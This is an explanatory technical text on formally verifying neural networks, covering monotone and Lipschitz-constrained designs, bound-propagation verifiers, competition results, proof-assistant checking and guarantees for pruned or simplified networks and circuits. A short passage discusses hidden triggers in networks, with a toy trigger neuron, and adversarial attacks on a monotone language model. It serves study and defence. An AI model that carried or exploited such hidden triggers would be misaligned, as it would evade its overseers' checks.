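The clamp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is monotone despite its weight of −1, so a sign check would wrongly reject it. The first neuron adds 1 to the slope when x > 0, and the second subtracts 1 when x > 1. Any x above 1 is also above 0, so the second neuron is active only when the first is, and the slope is never negative. Treating the neurons as independent would allow a slope of −1, with only the second active.

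A verifier has to track such dependencies among all the neurons. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) trains a network without sign constraints, then turns the search for a violation into a *mixed-integer linear program*. This is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, here a 0 or 1 for each ReLU. If the solver proves that there is no violation, the network is monotone on the whole domain. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes another approach, which alternates between training and verification and uses each counterexample to repair the network. Sartor and colleagues warn that both kinds of solver can need prohibitive computation. Penalising violations on the training data is much quicker but doesn't guarantee monotonicity on other inputs.

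Monotonicity is easy to check for a single bilinear layer because the slopes of a quadratic are linear functions. If each input has a lower and an upper limit, we find the smallest value of each slope by setting inputs with positive coefficients to their lower limits and the others to their upper limits. For example, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ has slopes 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, which are never negative when both inputs are between 0 and 1, so the function is monotone on that range.

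Equivariance is an equality between two functions, so it is often easier to test than monotonicity or convexity. To test whether a polynomial network is invariant to a swap of its inputs, we can multiply its first weight matrix by the swap matrix S and check whether the tensor distance between the modified and original networks, computed from their full symmetric tensors, is zero.

### What the constraints cost

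Sartor and colleagues compare monotone methods on public datasets where only some inputs should have a monotone effect. Their results include:

| Method | Loan defaults (accuracy) | Heart disease (accuracy) | Car fuel economy (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 65.2% | 89% | 10.31 |
| Min-max network | 64.9% | 75% | 10.14 |
| Unconstrained weights, then certified | 65.2% | not reported | not reported |
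| Sartor and colleagues | 65.4% | 94% | 7.34 |

The choice of method clearly matters on the two smaller tasks. But every method compared produces monotone models, so the table doesn't show how requiring monotonicity affects performance. The certified networks are the closest thing to an unconstrained baseline, and they did no better than Sartor and colleagues' design on any dataset where both have results. The constraint also applies to few inputs, such as 5 of 28 for loan defaults and 2 of 13 for heart disease.

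Non-negative weights can also make training unstable, because a sum of positive terms can grow explosively from layer to layer. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used small initial weights in its experiments for this reason.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, study networks that turn inputs into features and group similar inputs together. They prove that, under their assumptions, a monotone network can reproduce such a network's groups with at most twice as many features. A factor of two is plausible because any smooth function on a bounded range can be written as a difference of two increasing ones. Between −1 and 1, for example, x² is (x² + 2x) − 2x. The theorem does not limit the loss of accuracy after training.

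Monotone language models have been tested much less. Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, made the feed-forward layers monotone in T5-small, a model with about 60 million weights, and left its attention unconstrained. They report that summaries got only marginally worse, while the success rate of adversarial attacks fell from about 69% to 19%. They suggest that the constraint weakens the gradients that some attacks follow, so part of this drop may be because inputs that fool the model became harder to find, rather than rarer.

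Equivariance often improves accuracy when it matches the task, but it can reduce a small network's accuracy. Bökman and Kahl describe images in which a useful feature always appears in both orientations. A non-equivariant network can classify these images by detecting one orientation, while an equivariant network needs neurons for both.

### Properties without a known constraint

Designers can also end the network with a clamp to limit its output, or bound the weight matrices to limit how fast the output changes with the input. But no known weight constraint guarantees that a language model tells the truth, refuses dangerous requests or has no hidden trigger.

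Monotonicity, convexity and equivariance don't rule out triggers. The single neuron 1000·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.9) is monotone, convex and invariant to swapping its inputs. On the unit square, it outputs 0 over 99.5% of the area but 100 at (1, 1). Monotonicity does help locate a trigger, since the largest output must be at the top corner.

Truthfulness and refusal are harder to build in because nobody can define them as relations between input numbers. Cooper and colleagues instead choose directions inside the model that are meant to represent meanings, for example by training simple classifiers on pairs of weaker and stronger prompts. They prove that each feed-forward layer preserves order along those directions. Whether a direction tracks a meaning such as "more restrictive" has to be tested empirically, and the unconstrained attention layers can still reverse the order.

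## What bounds do the weights of a ReLU network or a transformer give?

Most networks in use don't multiply out into a formula, and nobody restricted their weights before training. We can still compute limits on their outputs from the weights. Tighter limits usually take more computation, as we can see on the clamp from the previous section:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

For x between −10 and 10, the true output range is 0 to 1, and the slope is never more than 1.

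### Multiplying the layer norms

A function has *Lipschitz bound* K if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ is at most K·‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. The smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. A matrix's Lipschitz constant is its *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The ReLU's is 1. When functions run one after another, their bounds multiply, so the product of its weight matrices' spectral norms is a Lipschitz bound for a ReLU network.

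The clamp's first layer turns x into (x, x − 1). Its weights form the column (1, 1) and the output weights form the row (1, −1). Both have length √2, so the product of the lengths is 2, twice the true constant. Since f(0) = 0, a bound of 2 implies only that the output stays between −20 and 20 on our domain.

The product is too big because it assumes that a change leaves the first layer along (1, −1), the direction that the second layer stretches most. That never happens here. If both neurons are on, the change points along (1, 1), which the second layer sends to 0. If only the first neuron is on, the change points along (1, 0) and keeps its length. Computing the exact constant would avoid the problem, but *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) notes that this is computationally hard, so researchers settle for upper bounds.

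### Intervals and linear bounds

Under interval propagation, the first neuron's input lies between −10 and 10 and the second's between −11 and 9, so their ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 10 and between 0 and 9. Subtracting the second from the first gives an output between −9 and 10. To reach 10, x would have to be 10 in the first neuron and at most 1 in the second.

*Linear bounds* avoid this by keeping track of x. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Then

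αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The upper limit is the straight line that joins the ReLU's values at l and u. For the clamp's first neuron it gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 5. For the second neuron we need a lower limit, because the network subtracts it, so we use ReLU(x − 1) ≥ α(x − 1). Together,

f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 5 − α(x − 1).

With α = 0, the right side reaches 10, which is no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel, so the upper limit is 5.5 everywhere. The same method gives a lower limit of −4.5.

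The best-known method of this kind, CROWN, starts at the output of a deep network and works backwards, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines until it has upper and lower limits on the output that are linear in the input. We can then find the worst corner of a box of inputs from the signs of the coefficients. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes α by gradient ascent. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, though a poor choice gives a looser one.

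Splitting the domain at 0 and 1 removes the remaining error. If x is at most 0, both neurons are off and f is 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and f equals x. Above 1, both are on and f is x − (x − 1) = 1. The range is therefore exactly 0 to 1. Linear bounds need only the split at 0, since for positive x they put f between 0.1x and 1. Interval bounds improve much less with the same splits, and still give −8 to 10 for x between 1 and 10.

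In a deep network, a case such as "this hidden neuron is on" rarely matches a simple range of inputs. The extension β-CROWN keeps the original box and adds a positive multiple of the neuron's input z to the upper bound, which is valid because z is not negative in that case. The extra term raises the bound on inputs that belong to the case and lowers it on the rest of the box, where the bound may have been highest.

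### Why certificates are usually local

The clamp's true range stays the same on large domains, but the limits don't:

| Method | x from 2 to 3 | x from −10 to 10 | x from −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | 0 to 2 | −20 to 20 | −200 to 200 |
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −9 to 10 | −99 to 100 |
| Linear bounds | exactly 1 | −4.5 to 5.5 | −49.5 to 50.5 |
| Linear bounds with splits | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
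| True range | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Linear bounds are exact for a neuron that is always on or always off. When x runs from 2 to 3, both neurons are always on, so the bounds are exact without any splits. A neuron is *unstable* if its input z can have either sign. If z runs from l to u, the neuron's upper line is −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU at z = 0. That gap is 5 when z runs from −10 to 10 but only 0.05 when z runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Enlarging the domain makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap at each one.

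Depth makes this worse, because a loose limit on one layer widens the ranges for the next, which makes more neurons unstable there. Depth can also loosen the other methods' bounds. Ten clamps in a row compute the same function as one, but their norm product is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Eight layers that each rotate a pair of inputs by 45 degrees return every input unchanged, but each rotation widens the intervals by a factor of √2, so the final intervals are 16 times too wide. The norm product is exact for these rotations.

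A verifier may also have to split each unstable neuron into its active and inactive cases, and 30 such neurons can produce about a billion combinations. This exponential growth is consistent with the general problem being coNP-hard. Most neurons stay stable within a small ball around a single input, which is why most practical certificates are local. If a network has only a few input dimensions, a verifier can instead divide the whole domain into small boxes and bound the output on each one.

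### What verifiers can handle

The yearly verification competition gives the best picture of current ability. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 problems, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. These are some of its results:

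| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

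The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a verification problem is. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. Solving those problems gives little evidence about what happens when every pixel can change.

The controller certificates are the main example of claims about a whole domain, though the networks are tiny. The verifier must check two safety properties at every state in a bounded region. For the sentence classifiers, the domain is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence. The winner refuted 662 of the 1,080 claims about these classifiers, but a counterexample in such a box needn't be the embedding of any sentence.

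Splitting accounts for much of the winner's success. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds with tuned slopes, without splitting. It proved 544 claims, while the winner proved 1,982, although SuperSimple also ran without a GPU.

Designers can make a network easier to certify by training it for that purpose, but this lowers accuracy. The competition included hard cases from six classifiers trained this way. One sorts photos into ten classes with 83.5% accuracy. When each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified that 66.0% of the test images would be classified correctly. A network trained for changes of 8/255 had 57.2% accuracy, and 35.5% of its test images were certified. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 problems were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each.

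The vision transformers are much simpler than those used in practice. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, they have two or three layers and use batch normalisation, which scales by constants fixed after training, in place of layer normalisation. Even so, the winner left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answers, so they accept a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers of this benchmark had already removed most images with findable counterexamples. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

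The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems with no penalties in the main track. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The winner received one penalty, on a benchmark designed to catch unsound tools. The competition also introduced a file format that can describe claims about two networks at once, which people need to compare a network with a simplified circuit.

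### Attention and gated layers

The norm product doesn't extend to standard transformers, because dot-product attention has no Lipschitz bound on unbounded inputs. To see why, let each token's vector be a single number and let all the weights be 1. The current token is x, and the two earlier tokens are t and −t. The attention scores are x², xt and −xt. At x = 0 all three are zero, so each token gets a third of the attention and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to x at that point is

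(2t² + 1)/3,

which is 67 when t = 10 and 6,667 when t = 100. The output is always an average of the tokens, so it can't exceed the largest of them, but a tiny change in x can swing the average from one extreme towards the other. No single K works for every t.

Gated layers have the same problem because they multiply two functions of the input. The simplest bilinear layer, x₁·x₂, has slope x₂ with respect to x₁, and x₂ can be arbitrarily large. By contrast, an ordinary ReLU layer has a finite Lipschitz constant that we can compute from its weights.

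Both kinds of layer have a finite constant if the inputs stay within a ball. For x₁·x₂ on vectors of length at most r, the constant is exactly r. Layer normalisation keeps its outputs within such a ball, but it is very sensitive to small inputs. Dividing vectors by their length sends (0.001, 0) to (1, 0) and (−0.001, 0) to (−1, 0), which multiplies the distance between them by 1,000, and shorter vectors give larger factors. Software usually adds a small number to the denominator, which makes the largest factor finite but still big.

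### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues removed normalisation and redesigned the transformer so that every part has a known bound. They made four main changes:

- **Adding a layer's output to its input.** The usual sum x + F(x) can double the bound at every layer, even if F has a bound of 1. With N layers, they use (1 − 1/N)·x + (1/N)·F(x), which keeps a bound of 1.
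- **Attention.** They divide the scores by the vector length d instead of by √d. Attention then has a known bound as long as its input vectors stay below a known size.
- **Activation function.** They divide GELU by its steepest slope, about 1.13.
- **Weights.** After every training step, they push the norm of each weight matrix below a chosen cap.

To compute the overall bound, the method first bounds how large the vectors can get at each layer, then uses those limits to bound each layer's sensitivity. A vector's size here is the root mean square of its entries, and a text's size is the size of its largest token vector.

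On Shakespeare's text, a model with about 2 million weights and a bound below 2 had a lower loss than a published baseline, 1.29 against 1.47, although that baseline may not have been carefully tuned. At 145 million weights, on internet text, the price was much higher:

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16, with four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
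| Standard model, no cap | none | 39.4% |

A bound of 10 is useful because it guarantees that the output scores change by at most 0.1 if no token's vector changes by more than 0.01. With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, guaranteeing the same limit on the scores would require input changes no larger than 10⁻²⁶⁵, so the certificate is useless in practice.

The model is probably far less sensitive than that. Its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, but it could still be sensitive to inputs outside that sample. The bound also grows rapidly with depth unless the weight norms stay at 1. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may need a different architecture or something better than a single global bound.

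The tradeoff was milder for a small image classifier. Two such networks, trained to the same 45% accuracy, had bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619. Attacks had to change the images more to fool the network with the smaller bound.

Local bounds for standard language models are at an early stage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to verify that GPT-2 keeps the same next token when its input vectors change slightly. At a radius of 0.002, its method reported success on 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor of 2, chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it reported success on 54%, but some of its certificates were wrong. None of the 450 cases tested with a factor of 2 was wrong, but choosing the factor by experiment doesn't make the method sound.

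### Rounding errors

All these bounds assume exact arithmetic. We proved that the clamp never exceeds 1 for x between −10 and 10, and the same argument covers every real number. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the clamp outputs 2 at x = 16,777,218. Numbers of that size can only be stored in steps of 2, so x − 1 rounds down to 16,777,216, and subtracting that from x gives 2. The problem doesn't arise between −10 and 10, because every subtraction that affects the output there is exact.

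A verifier's own calculations also introduce rounding errors, which it can account for by rounding every upper bound up and every lower bound down. PyRAT, which placed third in the 2026 competition, computes sound bounds in this sense on ordinary processors. Accounting for rounding in the network's own execution is harder.

The competition had to change its rules for this reason. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a claim's conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a claim while another scored points for a counterexample to a slightly relaxed version. The organisers now require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the domain. If the output violates the claim only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still scores, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

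### Checking certificates in a proof assistant

Verifiers can contain bugs, so it helps if a much simpler program can check their results. To check the clamp's limit of 5.5, we only need to confirm the two inequalities for the ReLUs and add them up. We don't need to know how anyone found the slope of 0.5. A long-term goal of the competition is to require checkable proofs.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if a small trusted program, its *kernel*, confirms every step. Researchers define a network once in TorchLean and can then run it, train it or prove things about it. This avoids a common error, in which a verifier analyses an exported copy of the network that treats padding or attention masks differently from the original.

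TorchLean proves a rule for each supported operation: if the true inputs lie within the given limits, the true output lies within the computed limits. Applying these rules in order gives limits on the whole network's output. An outside program such as α-CROWN can do the search and send its limits, slopes and case splits to Lean, which recomputes the steps and rejects any that don't match. A bug in the outside program may then prevent a valid certificate, but it can't make Lean accept a false one.

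The experiments are small. On 30 problems with digit classifiers, Lean proved none using intervals and 6 using linear bounds. An α-CROWN program outside Lean reported 13 as proved, but these count as theorems only once Lean has replayed them. In a separate experiment, Lean's checker certified 318 of 360 test images for a linear classifier of 8 × 8 digits, taking about 0.03 milliseconds each.

The same definition can use exact real numbers, intervals or a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, so it is clear which kind of computation a theorem covers. One stage of a controller experiment took about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. For the 30 digit problems, Lean instead used its fast built-in arithmetic, which its kernel can't check, so those results also depend on that arithmetic being correct.

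TorchLean can run networks on a GPU, but the proof does not cover the GPU code. Some GPU operations may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding. George and colleagues therefore list agreement between the GPU and the formal definition as an assumption that users must test or prove.

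## How far can a simplified version of a network stray from the original?

People make networks smaller, faster or easier to understand by removing weights (pruning), rounding them, or replacing part of the network with something more readable. They usually compare the simplified version, or *surrogate*, with the original on sample data. *SimCert* (2026) notes that evidence about the accuracy lost through pruning is mostly empirical, with no formal guarantee. A guarantee has to limit the difference between the two on every input in the domain.

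### One changed weight matrix

Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by W, and the surrogate uses W′ instead. The results differ by (W − W′)x, and the spectral norm ‖W − W′‖ limits the length of that difference:

‖Wx − W′x‖ ≤ ‖W − W′‖·‖x‖.

For a single matrix this limit is exact, because for every length, some x of that length reaches it. A ReLU after the matrix can't make the difference longer, because its Lipschitz constant is 1.

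The limit becomes loose as soon as another layer follows. Take the toy network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and remove both weights on x₂, which leaves 2·ReLU(x₁). The removed weights form a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose norm is √2. The output weights (1, 1) can increase a difference by another factor of √2, so the limit is 2 for inputs of length at most 1. The largest real difference is 1, at (0, 1), because the ReLU removes part of the change before it reaches the output. The norms don't reflect this.

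### Errors that grow with depth

In a deep network each layer receives an input that is already slightly wrong. Let Tₗ and T′ₗ be layer l of the original and the surrogate, and let hₗ and h′ₗ be their outputs for the same network input. Adding and subtracting T′ₗ(hₗ₋₁) gives

hₗ − h′ₗ = [Tₗ(hₗ₋₁) − T′ₗ(hₗ₋₁)] + [T′ₗ(hₗ₋₁) − T′ₗ(h′ₗ₋₁)].

The left bracket compares the two layers on the same input, so it is the new error that this simplification adds. Call its largest length δₗ. The right bracket runs the surrogate's layer on two slightly different inputs, so it is at most the surrogate layer's Lipschitz constant Kₗ times the error inherited from the layer below. Applying this from the bottom to the top of a network with L layers gives

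‖h_L − h′_L‖ ≤ Σₗ δₗ · Kₗ₊₁ · Kₗ₊₂ ⋯ K_L.

Each layer's error is multiplied by the constants of all the layers after it. Suppose every layer adds an error of 0.01 and has a constant of 1.5, and there are 12 layers. The worst case is

0.01 · (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5¹¹) = 0.01 · (1.5¹² − 1)/0.5 ≈ 2.57.

The first layer's 0.01 accounts for about 0.86 of this total. With a constant of 1, the total would be only 0.12. With 24 layers and a constant of 1.5, it would be about 337.

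A surrogate can reach this worst case. If every original layer multiplies a number by 1.5, and every surrogate layer does the same and then adds 0.01, the final gap equals the 2.57 above. If the surrogate's layers alternately add and subtract 0.01, the gap is only about 0.51, but the formula still gives 2.57 because it uses only the size of each error.

For L-layer networks without nonlinear functions, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves a version of the bound in terms of relative changes. If every matrix changes by a fraction r of its norm, the output changes by at most (1 + r)ᴸ − 1 times the product of all the norms and the input's length. With a 1% change per layer, (1 + r)ᴸ − 1 is about 0.13 for 12 layers and 1.7 for 100.

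When only some matrices change, the others add no new error but still multiply the error that reaches them. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much the gap between two class scores can change in this case. It bounds the gap instead of each score separately because the classifier's answer depends on the gap.

The new error δₗ depends on the size of the layer's input as well as on the change in its weights. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) therefore first limits the activations on a small ball around one input, using interval or linear bounds. It then applies the sum to a pruned network in the maximum norm, where a matrix's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This gives a limit τ on how much any class score can differ between the pruned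 network and the original. The gap between two scores can then differ by at most 2τ, so verifying that the pruned network's winning class leads by more than 2τ throughout the ball also certifies that the original picks the same class there.

Standard transformers need these limits on the activations, because their attention has no Lipschitz bound without them.

### Pruning, truncating and rounding

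For *pruning*, the matrix W − W′ contains exactly the removed weights. The worst case depends on their signs and positions as well as their number and size. Suppose we remove half a million weights of size 0.001 from a matrix with a million entries. If they have the same sign and fill a square block, the norm of the removed part is about 0.71. If they have random signs and positions, it is about 0.045. Standard software can compute the norm for the weights actually removed.

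The worst-case error of *low-rank truncation* is known exactly for a single matrix. Any matrix can be written as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where the vectors uᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as are the vectors vᵢ, and the *singular value* σᵢ is the factor by which the matrix stretches vᵢ. Truncation to rank r keeps the r terms with the largest singular values. For inputs of length 1, the worst-case error is the largest singular value dropped, and no other matrix of rank r has a smaller worst-case error. For example, cutting a matrix with singular values 5, 2 and 0.1 to rank 2 changes its output by at most 0.1 on these inputs.

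*Quantisation* rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values. Suppose a row has 768 weights between −1 and 1, stored in 8 bits. The 256 allowed values are 2/255 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0039. If every input entry is between −1 and 1, the row's output can therefore move by at most 3.0. We know the actual rounding errors, and their sizes typically add up to about half that, 1.5. The output moves by that much only if the input's signs match those of all 768 errors. For inputs with random signs, the output typically moves by about 0.06.

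These rounding errors also build up with depth. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) estimates their effect with a similar sum of products of weight matrices. It suggests that normalisation and skip connections may stabilise a network by keeping its weights small. For skip connections, any such benefit would have to come from smaller trained weights, because adding a layer's input to its output can by itself raise the Lipschitz bound.

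### Dropping eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

The eigendecomposition of an interaction matrix Q also gives the exact worst-case error of a simplification. Each eigenvector vᵢ contributes a term λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² to the output. Dropping some of these terms changes the output by at most the largest dropped |λᵢ| times ‖x‖², and an input along the corresponding eigenvector reaches this bound.

In Pearce and colleagues' classifier for pictures resembling one digit, one eigenvalue was 0.19 and the others were at most 0.04 in size. If we keep only the large one, we know without any test images that the layer's output changes by at most 0.04·‖x‖² on any vector x that enters the layer. The full and simplified versions can therefore disagree only on inputs whose score is within that amount of the decision threshold.

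Pearce and colleagues suggest that the leftover weights could plausibly yield proofs about a layer's outputs. In a deeper model, each layer's error becomes a term in the sum over layers. If each of a layer's 512 outputs is off by 0.04, the error vector has length about 0.9. If the layers above are also bilinear, they have finite Lipschitz constants only on a bounded domain.

### Running both networks side by side

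An alternative is to treat the difference of the two networks as a single network and give it to a verifier. This can work badly. *ReluDiff* (2020) reports that two leading verifiers of the time struggled to prove even that a network was the same as an exact copy of itself.

Bounding each network separately can overstate the difference between them, even when each is a single ReLU. Suppose the original computes ReLU(x), the simplified version computes ReLU(0.9x), and x ranges from −10 to 10. The true difference, original minus simplified, lies between 0 and 1. Separate linear bounds give ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 5 and ReLU(0.9x) ≥ 0.5x, so they only show that the difference is at most 5. The same method gives a lower limit of −4.5. For an exact copy, it gives a range of −5 to 5, although the true difference is always 0.

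*ReluDiff* uses *differential verification*, which tracks the difference between the two networks' values through both networks. The ReLUs' inputs differ by 0.1x, which is between −1 and 1. A ReLU never widens a difference or reverses its sign, so the outputs also differ by between −1 and 1. For an exact copy, the difference starts at 0 and stays there. *NeuroDiff* (2020) applies the idea neuron by neuron, with finer approximations, to a network and its compressed version or to two networks with slightly different training.

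Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, carry more information from layer to layer. If x and y are the activations of the two networks, the next layer produces

W₁x − W₂y = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y.

The difference is again an inherited error plus a new one. VeryDiff stores it as a *zonotope*, a set of vectors c + Gε in which every entry of ε ranges from −1 to 1, rather than as a single length. The two networks and their difference share entries of ε, so errors from the same source can cancel. Each ReLU neuron may be always on, always off or unstable in each network, which makes nine combinations. VeryDiff has a linear formula for six of them and uses a looser enclosure for the other three. If the final limits are too wide, it splits the input region in half and tries again.

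When checking whether two networks' outputs differ by less than ε, VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, it was more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN. The speedup depends on the two networks having similar weights. Because it splits only the input, VeryDiff isn't guaranteed to eventually settle every claim.

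Classifiers need a different claim, because a small difference in scores can still change the chosen class. *Top-1 equivalence* requires both networks to choose the same class on every input in the domain. Teuber and colleagues prove that checking this is coNP-complete. They also find that tracking the difference between the networks' scores doesn't help. If class A's lead over class B differs by at most 0.5 between the networks, a lead of 0.1 in the original could become a deficit of 0.4 in the surrogate, so the limit doesn't guarantee that both choose the same class. On large domains, top-1 equivalence is usually false anyway, because pruning shifts the decision boundary somewhere.

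VeryDiff checks for agreement only on inputs where the original network is confident. If the original gives a class a probability of at least 90%, that class's logit exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The simplified network must then choose the same class if none of these gaps changes by as much as 2.2, which VeryDiff can prove by tracking bounds on the difference between the two networks. It certified 327% more of these claims than α,β-CROWN. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the original is unsure, and it doesn't establish that the original's confidence is justified.

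Parts of a proof about the original network can sometimes be reused for the compressed one. When a verifier splits a ReLU network into cases, it rules out a case by finding a combination of active and inactive neurons that no violation can have. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether the same combinations still rule out a violation in the compressed network. They often did after quantisation, which mostly preserves which neurons are active. Pruning disturbed the similarity between neurons more and made the search longer. The paper acknowledges that overall speed may be unsatisfactory and attributes this largely to using a conventional solver.

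### Circuits with a guarantee

A circuit is a surrogate made from a network's own parts, and researchers usually check it on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to check it on regions instead. They define two properties, each with a tolerance δ:

- A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within δ of the full network's on every input in small balls around some chosen examples, with the other parts held at fixed values such as zero.
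- A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on each example stays within δ of the full network's when the other parts take any values that they could have, together, on some input in a given region.

To check input-robustness, they build one network from the original and a copy of the circuit. Both parts receive the same input, and the verifier tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching-robustness, the circuit receives the fixed example while the full network receives any input from the region, and extra connections copy the activations of the non-circuit parts from the full network into the circuit.

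The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, working back from the output. A removal stands only if the verifier certifies the smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs. They looked for a separate circuit for each batch of three images, with at least 100 batches per network:

| Network | Parts in full network | Sampled circuits that proved input-robust | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Mean time, certified |
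|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than half a second on average. All the certified circuits are input-robust because the certified search accepts only input-robust circuits. The percentages exclude sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out, which made up at most 5% for any network.

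How often the sampled circuits held in Hadad and colleagues' experiments depended on the size of the input changes, although they write that even infinitesimal changes break these circuits. For the runway network, 62% of sampled circuits held at a radius of 0.001 and 2% at 0.01. A larger radius also makes certified circuits less useful as simplifications. For digits at a radius of 0.05, the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

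Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed the check for patching-robustness. The certified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. On the photograph network, it kept 65.6 of 72 filters, and the verifier timed out on 31% of the circuits found by the ordinary methods. On digits, though, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons, fewer than the 19.2 and 20.0 in the ordinary ones.

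These certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of three images, so they don't establish what the network does for a whole class. The digit experiments on input-robustness also used a loose tolerance, allowing the circuit's score for the correct class to differ from the network's by up to 2, which doesn't guarantee that the two give the same answer. In one run of a related experiment, the empty circuit met the requirements.

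### What "smallest circuit" can mean

Researchers prefer small circuits because they are easier to understand, but a circuit that looks minimal may still contain useless parts. Hadad and colleagues use a network to distinguish four kinds of minimality. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1, and its six parts are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = 0. Here a ⊕ b is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six parts with ⊕. Equal parts cancel in pairs, so the output is x₂.

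| Kind | Requirement, for a circuit that matches the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

A search that simplifies a network by removing one part at a time can stop too early. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x equals x, but on inputs from 0 to 1, removing any single term changes the function. The search therefore keeps all three terms, although the last one alone computes the same function.

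This happens because a larger circuit can match the network less well than a smaller one. Here, adding the first ReLU(x) to a circuit that contains only x spoils the match. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts never spoils the match if the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust on suitable regions, and if activations of different parts can be combined freely. Under these conditions, a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. The requirement that activations combine freely is demanding, because the activations in a real network all depend on the same input.

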